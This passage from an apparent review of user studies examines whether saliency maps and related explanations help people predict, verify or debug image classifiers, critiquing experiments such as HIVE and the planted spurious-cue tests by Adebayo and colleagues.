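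| Maps seen in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| *Average accuracy without maps* | *61.6%* | *75.2%* | *59.9%* |

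An asterisk marks a significant improvement over no maps.

The husky result is the strongest evidence so far that saliency maps can help people predict a CNN's output. The experiment had a control group, which Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment lacked, and the placebo maps did not help. People with Grad-CAM were already 22 points ahead after five examples. But they had to learn only one rule, which concerned the background, a large and familiar feature.

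The largest gains in accuracy were about 21 percentage points for huskies and 10 for leaves. Utility exaggerates this difference a little because it depends on how well people do without maps. For leaves, their accuracy without maps was already 75.2%, so even perfect predictions would give a Utility of only 1.33, which is below Grad-CAM's score for huskies.

No single method was best in both scenarios. Colin and colleagues think the best method depends on the size of the features. Grad-CAM and occlusion mark broad areas, which is enough for snow but too coarse for the veins or edge of a leaf. Plain gradients pick out fine detail but break a snowy background into specks. Only SmoothGrad helped significantly in both scenarios, so they call it the most useful of the six.

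None of the explanations helped people predict the classifier's output for foxes. Shen and Huang had also found no benefit on ImageNet, and Colin and colleagues regard the two results as consistent. But Colin and colleagues' groups were too small to rule out a modest effect. With 30 people in each group making 21 predictions each, chance alone can shift the difference between two groups by about five points either way, so they could easily have missed a gain like the one Alqaraawi and colleagues found. The same margin weakens their suggestion that a wrong explanation is worse than none, because the placebo groups were only three or four points below the baseline for the animals and slightly above it for leaves.

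### Faithful maps and useful maps

Colin and colleagues used deletion, an automatic metric of faithfulness, to check whether the maps failed with foxes because they did not reflect what the network used. The maps of foxes were no less faithful than the others. Across methods, faithfulness had a weak and possibly negative relation to Utility, and some of the methods that scored best on faithfulness helped people least. Two other metrics predicted Utility no better.

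This comparison cannot show that faithfulness is unimportant. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, point out that saliency methods also differ in appearance and complexity, and that their faithfulness scores often differ only slightly. Less faithful maps might have helped people more because they were easier to read.

Baer and colleagues isolated the effect of faithfulness by controlling it directly. Two hundred people learned to predict how a simulated classifier sorted curves into two classes. Because the researchers had built the classifier, they knew which stretch of each curve determined its class. They highlighted a stretch that overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without feedback, while the highlighting remained visible.

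People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, and accuracy was no worse at 55% than at 70%. Faithfulness therefore matters to users, but small improvements may not. Even at 100% overlap, only some participants predicted well above chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier had used. The study deliberately used curves, which are less familiar than photographs, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. People can rely on prior knowledge when the images show foxes, so faithfulness may have a weaker effect with those images.

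### Where but not what

Colin and colleagues favour another explanation for the fox results: a saliency map shows where in the image the network's evidence lies, but not what that evidence is. This matters little when the highlighted areas of the two classes look different, as snow and grass do. When both maps highlight ears, however, the viewer still has to work out how the ears differ.

To test the idea, the researchers cut out the patches that each method marked as most important in the two classes and measured how alike they looked. They got a similarity score by subtracting LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference that approximates human judgements, from 1. The scores were 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves, 0.28 to 0.44 for leaves, and 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes. Higher similarity went with lower Utility, with a correlation of about −0.75 over the 18 combinations of method and scenario.

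The correlation is strong, but the 18 cases behind it are not independent. Much of it comes from the contrast between three scenarios, which also differed in the pictures, the networks and what participants knew beforehand. Any property that sets the foxes apart would correlate with Utility in much the same way. For example, ResNet-50's mistakes on foxes may follow no rule that people could learn from 15 examples, with or without maps. People without maps scored barely 60%, which fits this explanation equally well.

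Colin and colleagues also suggest that maps may stop being useful above some threshold of similarity. Their own figures are evidence against a single threshold. Integrated Gradients helped significantly with leaves even though its similarity was 0.411, higher than any method's for foxes.

Within a single scenario, the network and the classes stay the same, so a correlation across methods is more informative. With six methods in each scenario, it is about −0.97 for huskies and wolves, −0.62 for leaves and −0.31 for foxes. The strong correlation for huskies and wolves has a simpler possible explanation. Snow and grass look less alike than a wolf and a husky, so the methods with the lowest similarity may have been those that marked the background. Their maps would then have helped because they better showed where the evidence was. The hypothesis remains plausible because the format has this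 gap, but the correlation supports it only modestly.

### Adding the missing information

If people fail because maps omit the "what", an explanation that supplies it should help them with the foxes. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) tested this. All four researchers behind the Utility score also worked on CRAFT. The method finds patterns that recur in a network's internal activations for a class, treats each pattern as a concept, and illustrates it with the image crops that match it best. It also produces a separate saliency map for each concept, so a viewer sees both what the network responds to and where.

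CRAFT's Utility was 1.53 for huskies and wolves and 1.15 for leaves, higher than any saliency method. For foxes it was 0.87, lower than all six saliency methods. The extra information helped most where ordinary maps already worked, and did not help with foxes, the case the hypothesis was meant to explain. The hypothesis could still be right, since CRAFT may not have told people what to look for if crops of ears from the two kinds of fox also look alike. Fel and colleagues also weakened the comparison by reusing the earlier figures for the baseline and the saliency methods, so they compared new participants with old groups instead of randomly assigning people to all conditions.

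Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later repeated the procedure in *VisionLogic* with new participants in every condition, using pictures of otters and beavers instead of leaves. Of the 531 people recruited, 465 passed the checks. Their method, also called VisionLogic, finds the few internal features that are enough to reproduce a prediction. It then blurs regions of the picture until blurring one switches a feature off, and draws a box around that region.

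| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| *Average accuracy without explanations* | *68.2%* | *89.0%* | *85.7%* |

The most surprising result is CRAFT's Utility score, which fell from 1.53 to 0.89 on huskies and wolves. Geng and colleagues presented CRAFT's concepts as boxes to match their own, and this change of format may be partly responsible. A Utility score evidently depends on the pictures, participants and display as much as on the method, so a single run with 30 people per group is a weak basis for ranking methods.

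No explanation method beat the baseline for foxes this time either, but the test was much easier. People without explanations correctly predicted 85.7% of the classifier's answers, compared with 59.9% in the original experiment, which left little room for improvement. Geng and colleagues also object that scores bunched near 100% violate the assumptions of the statistical tests used before, so they use tests that make fewer assumptions. By those tests, VisionLogic was significantly better than every other condition on huskies and wolves. The objection probably matters less for the original saliency results, because group averages there were between 54% and 85%.

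It is also unclear whether this experiment had a placebo. Geng and colleagues describe their control as bottom-up saliency maps, which, like the earlier placebo, would not use the classifier. But they cite Simonyan and colleagues' gradient method, which does use it. No other condition used ordinary saliency maps, so the study provides no new results for Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a 2026 paper that includes vision transformers, the main alternative to CNNs, uses saliency maps to score where participants click on pictures. A RISE map determines how good each click is. When the researchers scored the same clicks with maps from another method, the average for one of the transformers fell from 0.803 to 0.692. These scores compare people's clicks with maps, so they can't show whether seeing a map would help anyone predict the classifier's answer.

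### Predicting what happens when patches disappear

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) follows Hase and Bansal in distinguishing forward simulation from counterfactual simulation. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts what the model will do when that input is changed. Shitole and colleagues gave their participants this kind of task.

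Their structured attention graphs divide a picture into a 7 × 7 grid of patches. A search program then looks for small sets of patches that preserve at least 90% of the network's confidence in its answer when everything else is hidden. For 80% of ImageNet pictures, ten or fewer of the 49 patches were enough. The graph shows up to three such sets, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Below each set, it shows what remains when one patch is removed, then another, with the confidence at each step. A viewer can see, for example, that a bird's head is enough by itself, and that removing the patch with the beak halves the confidence.

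In each of ten questions, sixty engineering students predicted which partly covered picture VGG would classify more confidently, first without an explanation and then with one. Their first answers were close to random. Students given the graph then averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10, compared with 5.3 for Grad-CAM and 5.4 for I-GOS, a method that searches for an informative mask. Guessing would average 5, so the two saliency methods hardly helped. Students with the graph were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while those with saliency maps were about equally confident either way.

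The comparison favored the graph, because it lists the network's confidence for partly covered versions of the same picture, which is very close to what the students were asked about. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that shared patches with it. Another 40 students tested reduced versions, and scores fell significantly when either the clicking or the graph structure was missing. The graph without clicking still beat both saliency methods, so the highlighting does not explain all of the graph's advantage.

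The graph is clearly better than a saliency map for showing how a network would treat a partly hidden object. But the students, unlike the participants in the husky and fox experiment, never had to predict the network's answer for a new photograph. A graph that describes one bird in detail might be no better than a saliency map at helping people predict the answer for another bird.

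## Experiments in which people judge whether the classifier is right

A correctness judgement task, in which people accept or reject the classifier's answer, is closer to everyday use than an output prediction task, because anyone working with a classifier normally sees its output. The scores need careful reading, though, because they mix two things. Suppose the classifier is right in a share q of cases, and a person accepts a share A of its right answers and a share B of its wrong ones. Then

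accuracy = q × A + (1 − q) × (1 − B)

A saliency map can improve people's accuracy by leading them to accept more of the classifier's right answers or fewer of its wrong ones. If the map simply makes them readier to accept any answer, as Lai and Tan's shaded words did, both acceptance rates rise, which helps only if the classifier is usually right. People have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones only if the gap between the two rates grows.

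*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found such a shift in an experiment without saliency maps. Its 240 participants judged used-car prices with advice from a model that combined photographs and technical specifications. They followed the advice more often when the screen showed that the photographs and specifications pointed to the same conclusion. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more.

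### Maps, scores and similar pictures

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to judge whether ResNet-34 had classified pictures correctly. ResNet-34 is a smaller relative of ResNet-50 and is 73.3% accurate on ImageNet. About half the participants saw ordinary ImageNet pictures, and the others saw pictures from Stanford Dogs, a collection of 120 breeds that most people can't tell apart.

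Everyone saw the picture, the network's label and its confidence score. One group saw nothing else and served as the baseline. Two groups also saw a map, one group from Grad-CAM and the other from Extremal Perturbation. A fourth group saw a placebo map from PoolNet, a program that marks the most conspicuous object in a picture and has no access to the classifier. The last group saw three training pictures from the predicted class, chosen because their representations in the network's last convolutional layer were the most similar to the test picture's. Nguyen and colleagues had also tried plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP in a pilot study, but dropped them because the maps were too noisy to be useful.

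Before each question, all participants read a short definition of the label and saw three typical pictures of the class, so even the baseline group had examples for comparison. They practised on five pictures with feedback and then answered 40 questions, ten of which were attention checks.

The test set for each collection had 450 pictures. The network labeled 150 correctly and 150 incorrectly. The other 150 were adversarial pictures, which had tiny alterations that made the network mislabel them.

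| What people saw besides picture and label | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Score and Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Score and Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Score and placebo map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Score and three similar pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did 0.1 points better with Grad-CAM than with the confidence score alone, and the differences among the three kinds of map were not significant. People did significantly better with similar pictures than with Grad-CAM or the placebo. On dogs, they did significantly worse with either similar pictures or Extremal Perturbation than with the confidence score alone.

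Because the network was wrong about two-thirds of the pictures, a person who rejected every answer would have scored about 67%. Every group beat this score on ImageNet, but none did on dogs. But as in Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment, the participants had no reason to expect so many errors.

### A map that ignores the classifier

The placebo result matters more than the ranking of the methods. People did only half a point better with Grad-CAM's map than with the placebo, PoolNet's map, which unlike Grad-CAM's does not depend on the network.

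One test picture, a bee-eater that the network labels "lorikeet", suggests why. A map that marks the bird fits either name, but the similar pictures show that lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that this bird lacks. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the maps often highlight just the main object, whether the network is right or wrong.

The experiment can't prove that the two kinds of map are equally useful. With just over 30 people per group and a standard deviation of about eight points, chance can shift the difference between two groups by about four points either way. Grad-CAM could still have a modest advantage, but there is no sign of one in the data.

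Researchers can also test, without participants, whether the maps contain any sign of an error. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports that maps for chest X-rays did poorly at detecting errors. If that holds for other kinds of images, training would not enable people to identify errors from a map.

### From a tenth of a point to four points

Nguyen and colleagues also report a much larger benefit from the same experiment. They estimated how people would do on ImageNet itself, with no adversarial pictures and mostly correct labels. People would be right 84.8% of the time with the confidence score and up to 88.8% with a map. The network alone, accepting any label with a confidence of at least 0.55, scored 80.8%.

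The estimate depends on how they chose the pictures. They called a picture easy if the network was right with a confidence of at least 0.8 or wrong with a confidence below 0.3. A picture was hard if the network was wrong with a confidence of at least 0.8 or right with a confidence below 0.3, and medium if the confidence was between 0.4 and 0.6. They tested 50 right and 50 wrong answers at each level, then weighted the results by how common each kind is in ImageNet.

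Grad-CAM helped most on easy pictures that the network had classified correctly. People accepted 98.0% of these answers with the map and 92.2% without it. Only 50 of the 450 pictures in the full test were of this kind, so the improvement hardly affected the total. But easy pictures make up 75% of the weighted estimate, and the network is right about most of them, so the same improvement accounts for nearly all of the four points.

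The headline figure is fragile because each picture had only about two judgements per method. The percentages match 8 wrongful rejections out of 103 without the map and 2 out of 101 with it, so a difference of six judgements accounts for most of the benefit. The placebo map also raised acceptance of correct answers, to 95.7%, so more than half of the improvement required no information about the classifier.

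The comparison with the network alone also slightly favors people. The network's 80.8% covers all of ImageNet, while the estimates for people leave out pictures with confidence between 0.3 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8, about a fifth of the total. On the remaining pictures, the acceptance rule is right for every easy one and wrong for every hard one. If it is right for half of the medium ones, its accuracy is about 84%, roughly the same as that of people with the confidence score.

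### Readier to accept, no better at catching errors

In an appendix, Nguyen and colleagues report figures for the two rates used in the formula at the start of this section. The figures below are for the pictures without adversarial alterations.

| What people saw | ImageNet: right answers accepted | ImageNet: wrong answers accepted | Dogs: right answers accepted | Dogs: wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
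| Confidence score | 85.6% | 39.2% | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% | 39.7% | 79.0% | 67.5% |
| Placebo map | 83.8% | 39.6% | 71.2% | 53.8% |
| Similar pictures | 89.3% | 36.7% | 79.6% | 67.0% |

Neither of the real maps helped people catch more errors in either collection. With Extremal Perturbation, people clearly over-relied on the map, accepting about two-thirds of the wrong dog labels, nine percentage points more than with the confidence score alone. A map that marks part of a dog's body seems to confirm the label, although it gives a lay person no way to tell one breed from another. On the adversarial dogs, too, people caught the most errors when they saw only the confidence score.

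The dog results also show how much a verdict on an explanation method can depend on q. On the realistic mix of pictures, the network alone scored 81.1%. People who saw only the confidence score, or the score and a map, did worse, scoring 76.5% in the comparison that Nguyen and colleagues quote. People who saw similar pictures scored 82.9%, the best result, although they had done significantly worse than the baseline on the full set. They accepted 97.5% of the easy right answers, which make up 71% of the realistic mix, so their readiness to accept answers looked like skill there, although it lowered their score on the full set. Across many user studies, Müller found that the classifier's accuracy strongly affected the outcome and the explanation method had little effect. Explanations that only changed people's readiness to accept answers would produce that pattern.

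### Examples and experts

Only the similar pictures on ImageNet improved both rates. They also helped most on the adversarial ImageNet pictures, where people caught 75.1% of the errors, about four percentage points more than with the confidence score. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a related result by Chen and colleagues, who tested explanations of classifiers for tables and texts. For both kinds of data, people's overall performance improved when they were shown examples, but not when the important inputs were highlighted.

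Similar pictures have an advantage over maps in this task because they show what the label means. A person can compare them with the test picture and decide whether the label fits without learning anything about the network. They are therefore useful for checking answers, but they may not explain the network any better than a map does.

Lack of expertise does not seem to explain the weak results for maps. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five who used Grad-CAM scored 68.0%, and the six who used similar pictures scored 76.7%. The groups were too small to establish the size of the difference, and no expert did the test without an explanation. Assignment also may not have been random, because the researchers recruited each group for its familiarity with its own method. Still, the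 result does not support the idea that maps work well for people who understand how a program computes them.

### Do automatic metrics predict who succeeds?

Nguyen and colleagues also used the experiment to check three automatic metrics, including the pointing game, that give higher scores to maps that mark the object in a picture. If these metrics measure usefulness, people should have judged the classifier more accurately when the map scored well. The correlations between map score and human accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both collections.

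Each method received only about two judgements per picture, so people's accuracy on a picture could usually be only 0%, 50% or 100%, and such coarse values weaken any correlation with the metrics. The researchers also used only pictures that the network had classified correctly, so they did not test whether a metric can predict how well a map reveals errors. The result still rules out a strong and simple link between how well a map marks the object and how much it helps people judge the network's answer.

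### HIVE: one explanation or four

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) designed a test that works for saliency maps and other kinds of explanation. They used it to study four methods, with 950 online workers split evenly among 19 studies. One method was Grad-CAM. Another was BagNet, a network that adds up the evidence for each class from small regions of the picture, so its map shows exactly the values it adds. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, compare parts of a picture with patches stored from training pictures.

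The pictures came from ImageNet and a collection of 200 bird species. Kim and colleagues hid the names of the predicted classes so that people could not ignore the explanation and just compare the name with the picture.

In the agreement task, workers saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that it was correct.

| Method and pictures | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
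|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

In every study, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even when the prediction is wrong. The figures don't quite show that, because every group saw explanations. With the class names hidden, a group without them would have had nothing to judge. People may already assume that a classifier is right about two times in three. Alqaraawi and colleagues' participants expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, and the dog group that saw only a confidence score accepted 66.7% of the labels on unaltered pictures. It is safer to conclude that the explanations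 did little to correct a belief that people probably already held.

Workers who trust every explanation would find it harder to do well on the distinction task, in which they saw explanations for four classes side by side and had to choose the correct class. Random guesses would be correct 25% of the time. For Grad-CAM and BagNet, workers also chose the class they thought the network had predicted.

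With Grad-CAM on birds, people chose the correct class 71.2% of the time when the network was right but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. In the latter case, they could still identify the network's prediction 53.6% of the time. This is probably because the map for the predicted class tends to stand out from the other three, and people take this as a sign that the class is correct. They can then often identify the network's prediction without being able to tell whether it is right. The pattern was similar but weaker on ImageNet, where people chose the correct class 51.2% of the time when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong.

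BagNet is a useful comparison because its maps are known to be faithful. The network predicts the class whose map has the highest total, so people only had to pick the map with the most red and the least blue to identify its prediction. They identified it for 50.4% of the network's correct predictions on birds and 30.0% of its incorrect ones. The maps for the leading classes evidently looked too similar.

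Workers still valued the explanations. They said they would give up a model with explanations only for a more accurate one, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk uses. They rated their own understanding lower after learning their scores, and several said they had expected to do better.

### Was the test fair?

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise HIVE for asking people to give finely graded ratings, which are unreliable because people may not agree on what each option means. They also object that nothing indicates the workers could tell 200 kinds of birds apart, that the rectangles around the stored patches covered more than the model had used, and that HIVE hid the values a prototype model uses to weigh its evidence.

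The point about ratings is reasonable for the agreement task, where noisy answers could hide a real difference between right and wrong predictions. It is weaker for the distinction task, where workers chose one of four options and still failed on wrong predictions. The last two objections apply only to ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, the kind of model Davoodi and colleagues set out to study.

Kim and colleagues chose birds because workers would not recognise the species and would have to rely on the explanation. The task is artificial, though, because the experiment does not let workers see the name of the species and look it up, as someone using a bird classifier could. Kim and colleagues accept that their setting is far from real use and that 50 people per study is a small sample. For Grad-CAM, the missing baseline is a more serious problem than the rating scale.

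### Guessing ages from faces

Some classifiers' answers can be close without being exactly right. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 online participants to guess people's ages from photographs, which both people and networks can do, but not very well. Most participants saw a CNN's estimate before they guessed, so they had to decide how much to trust it.

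The researchers varied the quality of the maps but always showed estimates from the same good network. One group saw that network's Integrated Gradients maps, which mostly marked the eyes, facial lines, mouth and nose. A second group saw maps from a network that the researchers had spoiled by making the brightness of the background depend on the person's age. These maps often marked the background as well as the face. A third group saw random blotches near the edge of the picture.

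| What people saw with the face | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 |
| The network's estimate | 8.4 |
| Estimate and its own map | 8.0 |
| Estimate and the spoiled network's map | 8.5 |
| Estimate and random map | 8.7 |
| Estimate from "Pat", a cartoon robot | 8.0 |

The estimate reduced people's errors, but adding the maps brought no significant improvement, and a named cartoon robot did as well as the best map. The three kinds of map did rank in the expected order, and Chu and colleagues had planned the study to detect differences of one year, so they could have missed a benefit of a few months.

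They measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the network's estimate. Neither kind of faulty map reduced trust significantly, even when the estimate was poor. This counts against the claim that maps help people trust a classifier to the right degree, because a map that marks the wall behind a face should make them trust it less. Participants rated the real maps 5.4 out of 7 for being clear and reasonable, and the random ones 4.7. Some noticed the fault, including one who wrote that the network was bad at recognising faces, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

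That reasoning is reasonable, because the estimates came from a good network and the researchers had told participants how accurate it was, so ignoring a bad map was often the right decision. The study shows that participants judged the estimate mainly by how plausible it seemed, and that the map had little influence. Because the network was good, the study can't show that people would follow a bad one to the same extent.

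A further group studied a set of example maps in advance and read a summary of the regions that mattered most, but saw no estimates and no maps of the faces they judged. Their errors were 1.2 years smaller than those of people without help. Maps of the individual faces, also shown without estimates, had no significant effect. The summary may have taught people where age generally shows on a face, which they could then apply to every picture.

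### Adding words to the map

*Do Language Models Help or Harm?* used a task on dog breeds to test whether a written explanation helps when people can't tell what a map means. Participants saw the network's prediction with either a Grad-CAM map alone or a map and a text by OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The text made them more confident, especially when the network was right, but no more accurate overall. They also accepted more of the wrong predictions when they had the text. Both conditions included a map, so the experiment measures how much the text added to over-reliance, but not how much the map had already caused.

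## Experiments in which people look for faults in the model

Researchers most often claim that saliency maps are useful to developers for finding faults in a model. To test this, they need a classifier with a fault that they know about and the participants don't, so they usually plant one. They train one network normally and another with a defect, such as a spurious cue in the training pictures, wrong labels or damaged weights. Then they test whether participants who see the maps can tell the faulty network from the sound one.

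### Would you sell this dog classifier?

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Most had some experience with machine learning. The participants looked at photographs of dogs with a network's answers and saliency maps made with plain gradients, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They rated whether they would recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

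The network was a ResNet-50 that classified dogs into ten breeds. One version was sound and three were faulty. The researchers trained one faulty version on random labels, reset the last layer of another to random weights, and trained the third on pictures in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon behind every beagle. In a fifth condition, the sound version had to classify breeds outside its ten classes.

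Participants clearly rejected the network trained on random labels, giving it median ratings of 1 or 2. They also rejected the network with the damaged layer and the one tested on unfamiliar breeds. In all three cases they mostly cited the wrong answers as their reason and rarely the maps. This leaves open whether maps can help people find such faults, because anyone who sees a pug labelled "Saint Bernard" can reject the network without a map. Adebayo and colleagues concede that people might rely less on the labels in a task they know nothing about.

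The maps may be of little help, though, in finding wrong training labels. In a separate test without participants, the researchers trained a small CNN to tell birds from dogs with 10% of the training labels flipped. They then compared its maps for the mislabelled pictures with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The pairs scored between 0.73 and 0.99 for visual similarity, where 1 means identical.

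The planted backgrounds are a better test of the maps. The test pictures had the same backgrounds as the training pictures, so the network's answers were presumably almost all correct and did not reveal the fault.

| Maps | Sound network (median rating) | Network trained on planted backgrounds (median rating) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 |

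Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models from the maps. For this fault, they note that the ratings varied widely and that some participants still recommended the network. Their conclusion is harsh given the two-point drop with two of the three methods, especially as most participants said the maps had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected.

Nobody did the task without maps, so the study can't show how much of the drop in ratings came from the pictures rather than the maps. A participant might have noticed that all the beagles stood in front of a canyon. The ratings with Integrated Gradients are some evidence against this, because odd backgrounds should have lowered them too.

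The rating also measures imperfectly whether people detect a fault. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, report that people in their pilot studies considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. A tester who recommends the dog classifier may have missed the problem with the backgrounds, or may have noticed it and decided that the network was accurate enough to sell.

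### When nobody suspects the cue

Saliency maps make it much easier to find a spurious cue if the developer already suspects it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe an engineer who receives a network that relies on a hospital tag to detect arthritis in knee X-rays. If she suspects the tag, she can pick X-rays that carry it, compute maps for the class associated with it, and check whether the tag stands out. Otherwise, she has no reason to choose those X-rays or that class, and maps of X-rays without the tag can't highlight it.

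*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) demonstrates the last point with a red patch planted in training pictures. The network labelled a picture of a sheep "cow". That picture had no patch, so a Grad-CAM map of it could not reveal the problem. The researchers found the patch only by tracing the answer back to the training pictures that had influenced it most and marking the influential pixels there.

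Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 experiment had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers warned only a randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues. Everyone rated dog classifiers on the same five-point scale as before. The researchers counted a network as faulty only if adding the cue to pictures from other classes made it assign more than 85% of them to the cue's class, and as sound only if that figure was below 10% for every cue.

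Some participants saw only the network's answers. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, a ranking of the training pictures by their influence on the answer, or scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a named concept.

| Median rating | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
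| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The saliency maps lowered the unwarned group's median rating of the faulty network from 4 to 3, a significant difference, while the median for the sound network stayed at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so no group without a warning rejected the faulty network. The influence ranking seems only to have made people more cautious about every network.

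More surprisingly, the warning didn't help people with maps. Although they now had some idea of what to look for, their median rating of the faulty network was still 3 on a five-point scale. Only people with both a warning and TCAV scores rejected it, perhaps because TCAV scores each concept separately, so someone who suspects a cue can look up its score. However, medians on a five-point scale may hide smaller changes.

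Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that explanations can confirm a visible cue if the user knows about it in advance. For saliency maps, they base this conclusion on calculations, not participants' decisions. They compared maps of pictures containing a planted tag with an ideal map that marked only the tag. For the faulty dog classifier, the similarity was 0.71 to 0.88, depending on the method.

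The maps from the fault-free dog classifier, which did not use the tag, still scored 0.73 to 0.81 on the same comparison. With plain gradients, they were closer to the ideal map than the faulty network's maps were (0.76 against 0.71). A developer who suspects the tag and sees it marked could easily conclude that a fault-free network is faulty. The two networks were easier to tell apart on hand X-rays, where the faulty network's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 and the fault-free network's scored 0.46 to 0.61. When the cue was a blurred background, the maps were unreliable even for someone who knew about the cue.

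The researchers also compared the two networks' maps on dog pictures without the tag, to imitate a developer who doesn't know the cue. The similarity was about 0.4 for three methods and 0.64 for guided backpropagation. They take this as evidence that the maps don't reveal an unknown cue. But by their own rule of thumb, 0.4 means only weak similarity, so the maps from those three methods did differ. A better argument for their conclusion is that a developer usually has only one network and no sound one to compare it with. Even if she had both, the difference between their maps would not tell her what the cue was.

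*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different score for the same situation and argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues after all. A better score is useful, but it doesn't show that a person looking at the explanations would notice the cues.

More recent user studies can also reveal the cue to participants. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants mark the spurious concepts in two models that base their answers on concepts. The instructions explain shortcut learning with the example of wolves and snow, and for one model the researchers had added possibly spurious concepts to the list. Such a study can show whether people recognise a bad concept when asked to look for one, but not whether they would look without being asked. Correcting the model is a further step, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious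 Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares methods for doing so when data are scarce and the cue is strong.

### How practitioners search

Developers in real projects choose which pictures to examine, form a suspicion and check it, rather than rating a single map on a scale. For *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) watched 18 machine-learning practitioners do this for an hour each. The practitioners had to take over a classifier of ten bird species from a fictitious intern and decide whether it was ready for use.

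The researchers had planted several faults. Every training picture of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other training picture did. The network also recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them. Some faults caused visible mistakes, for example when a picture showed a gila woodpecker without a cactus. Others stayed hidden because the test pictures contained the same cue, so the network still answered correctly.

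The practitioners could explore a table of the network's mistakes, SmoothGrad maps, lists of features described in words, such as "cactus", and an expert's description of each species. On average they found 3.5 faults and a suitable correction for each, and the most successful found seven. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group without explanations. The researchers also raised four specific failures with each person towards the end, so the count includes faults that people may not have found alone.

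Participants did not think of the hidden faults unless the researchers prompted them. They concentrated on classes with many errors and often forgot that the model could rely on the wrong feature even for a class it identified accurately. Some discovered such a fault by accident, because the screen for a mistake also showed maps of correctly classified birds, and one of those maps highlighted something irrelevant. Others noticed "water" or "branch" in the lists of features.

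Some participants assumed that if the model's answer was right, the map must show relevant features. When a model relies on a hidden cue, that assumption keeps people from noticing the fault. One participant decided after a few pictures that the network relied too much on colour, looked at other species to confirm it, and stopped searching. Balayn and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Maps can encourage it because people can find something in them to fit almost any suspicion, but the same tool led other participants to check their ideas on more pictures.

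Practitioners with the most experience in computer vision relied mainly on saliency maps, which they already knew. Those with less experience switched more freely between maps and lists. The lists make hidden faults easier to find because they summarise many pictures. A cactus in one map may be a coincidence, but "cactus" at the top of the list for a whole class is hard to overlook.

### Pictures sorted by score

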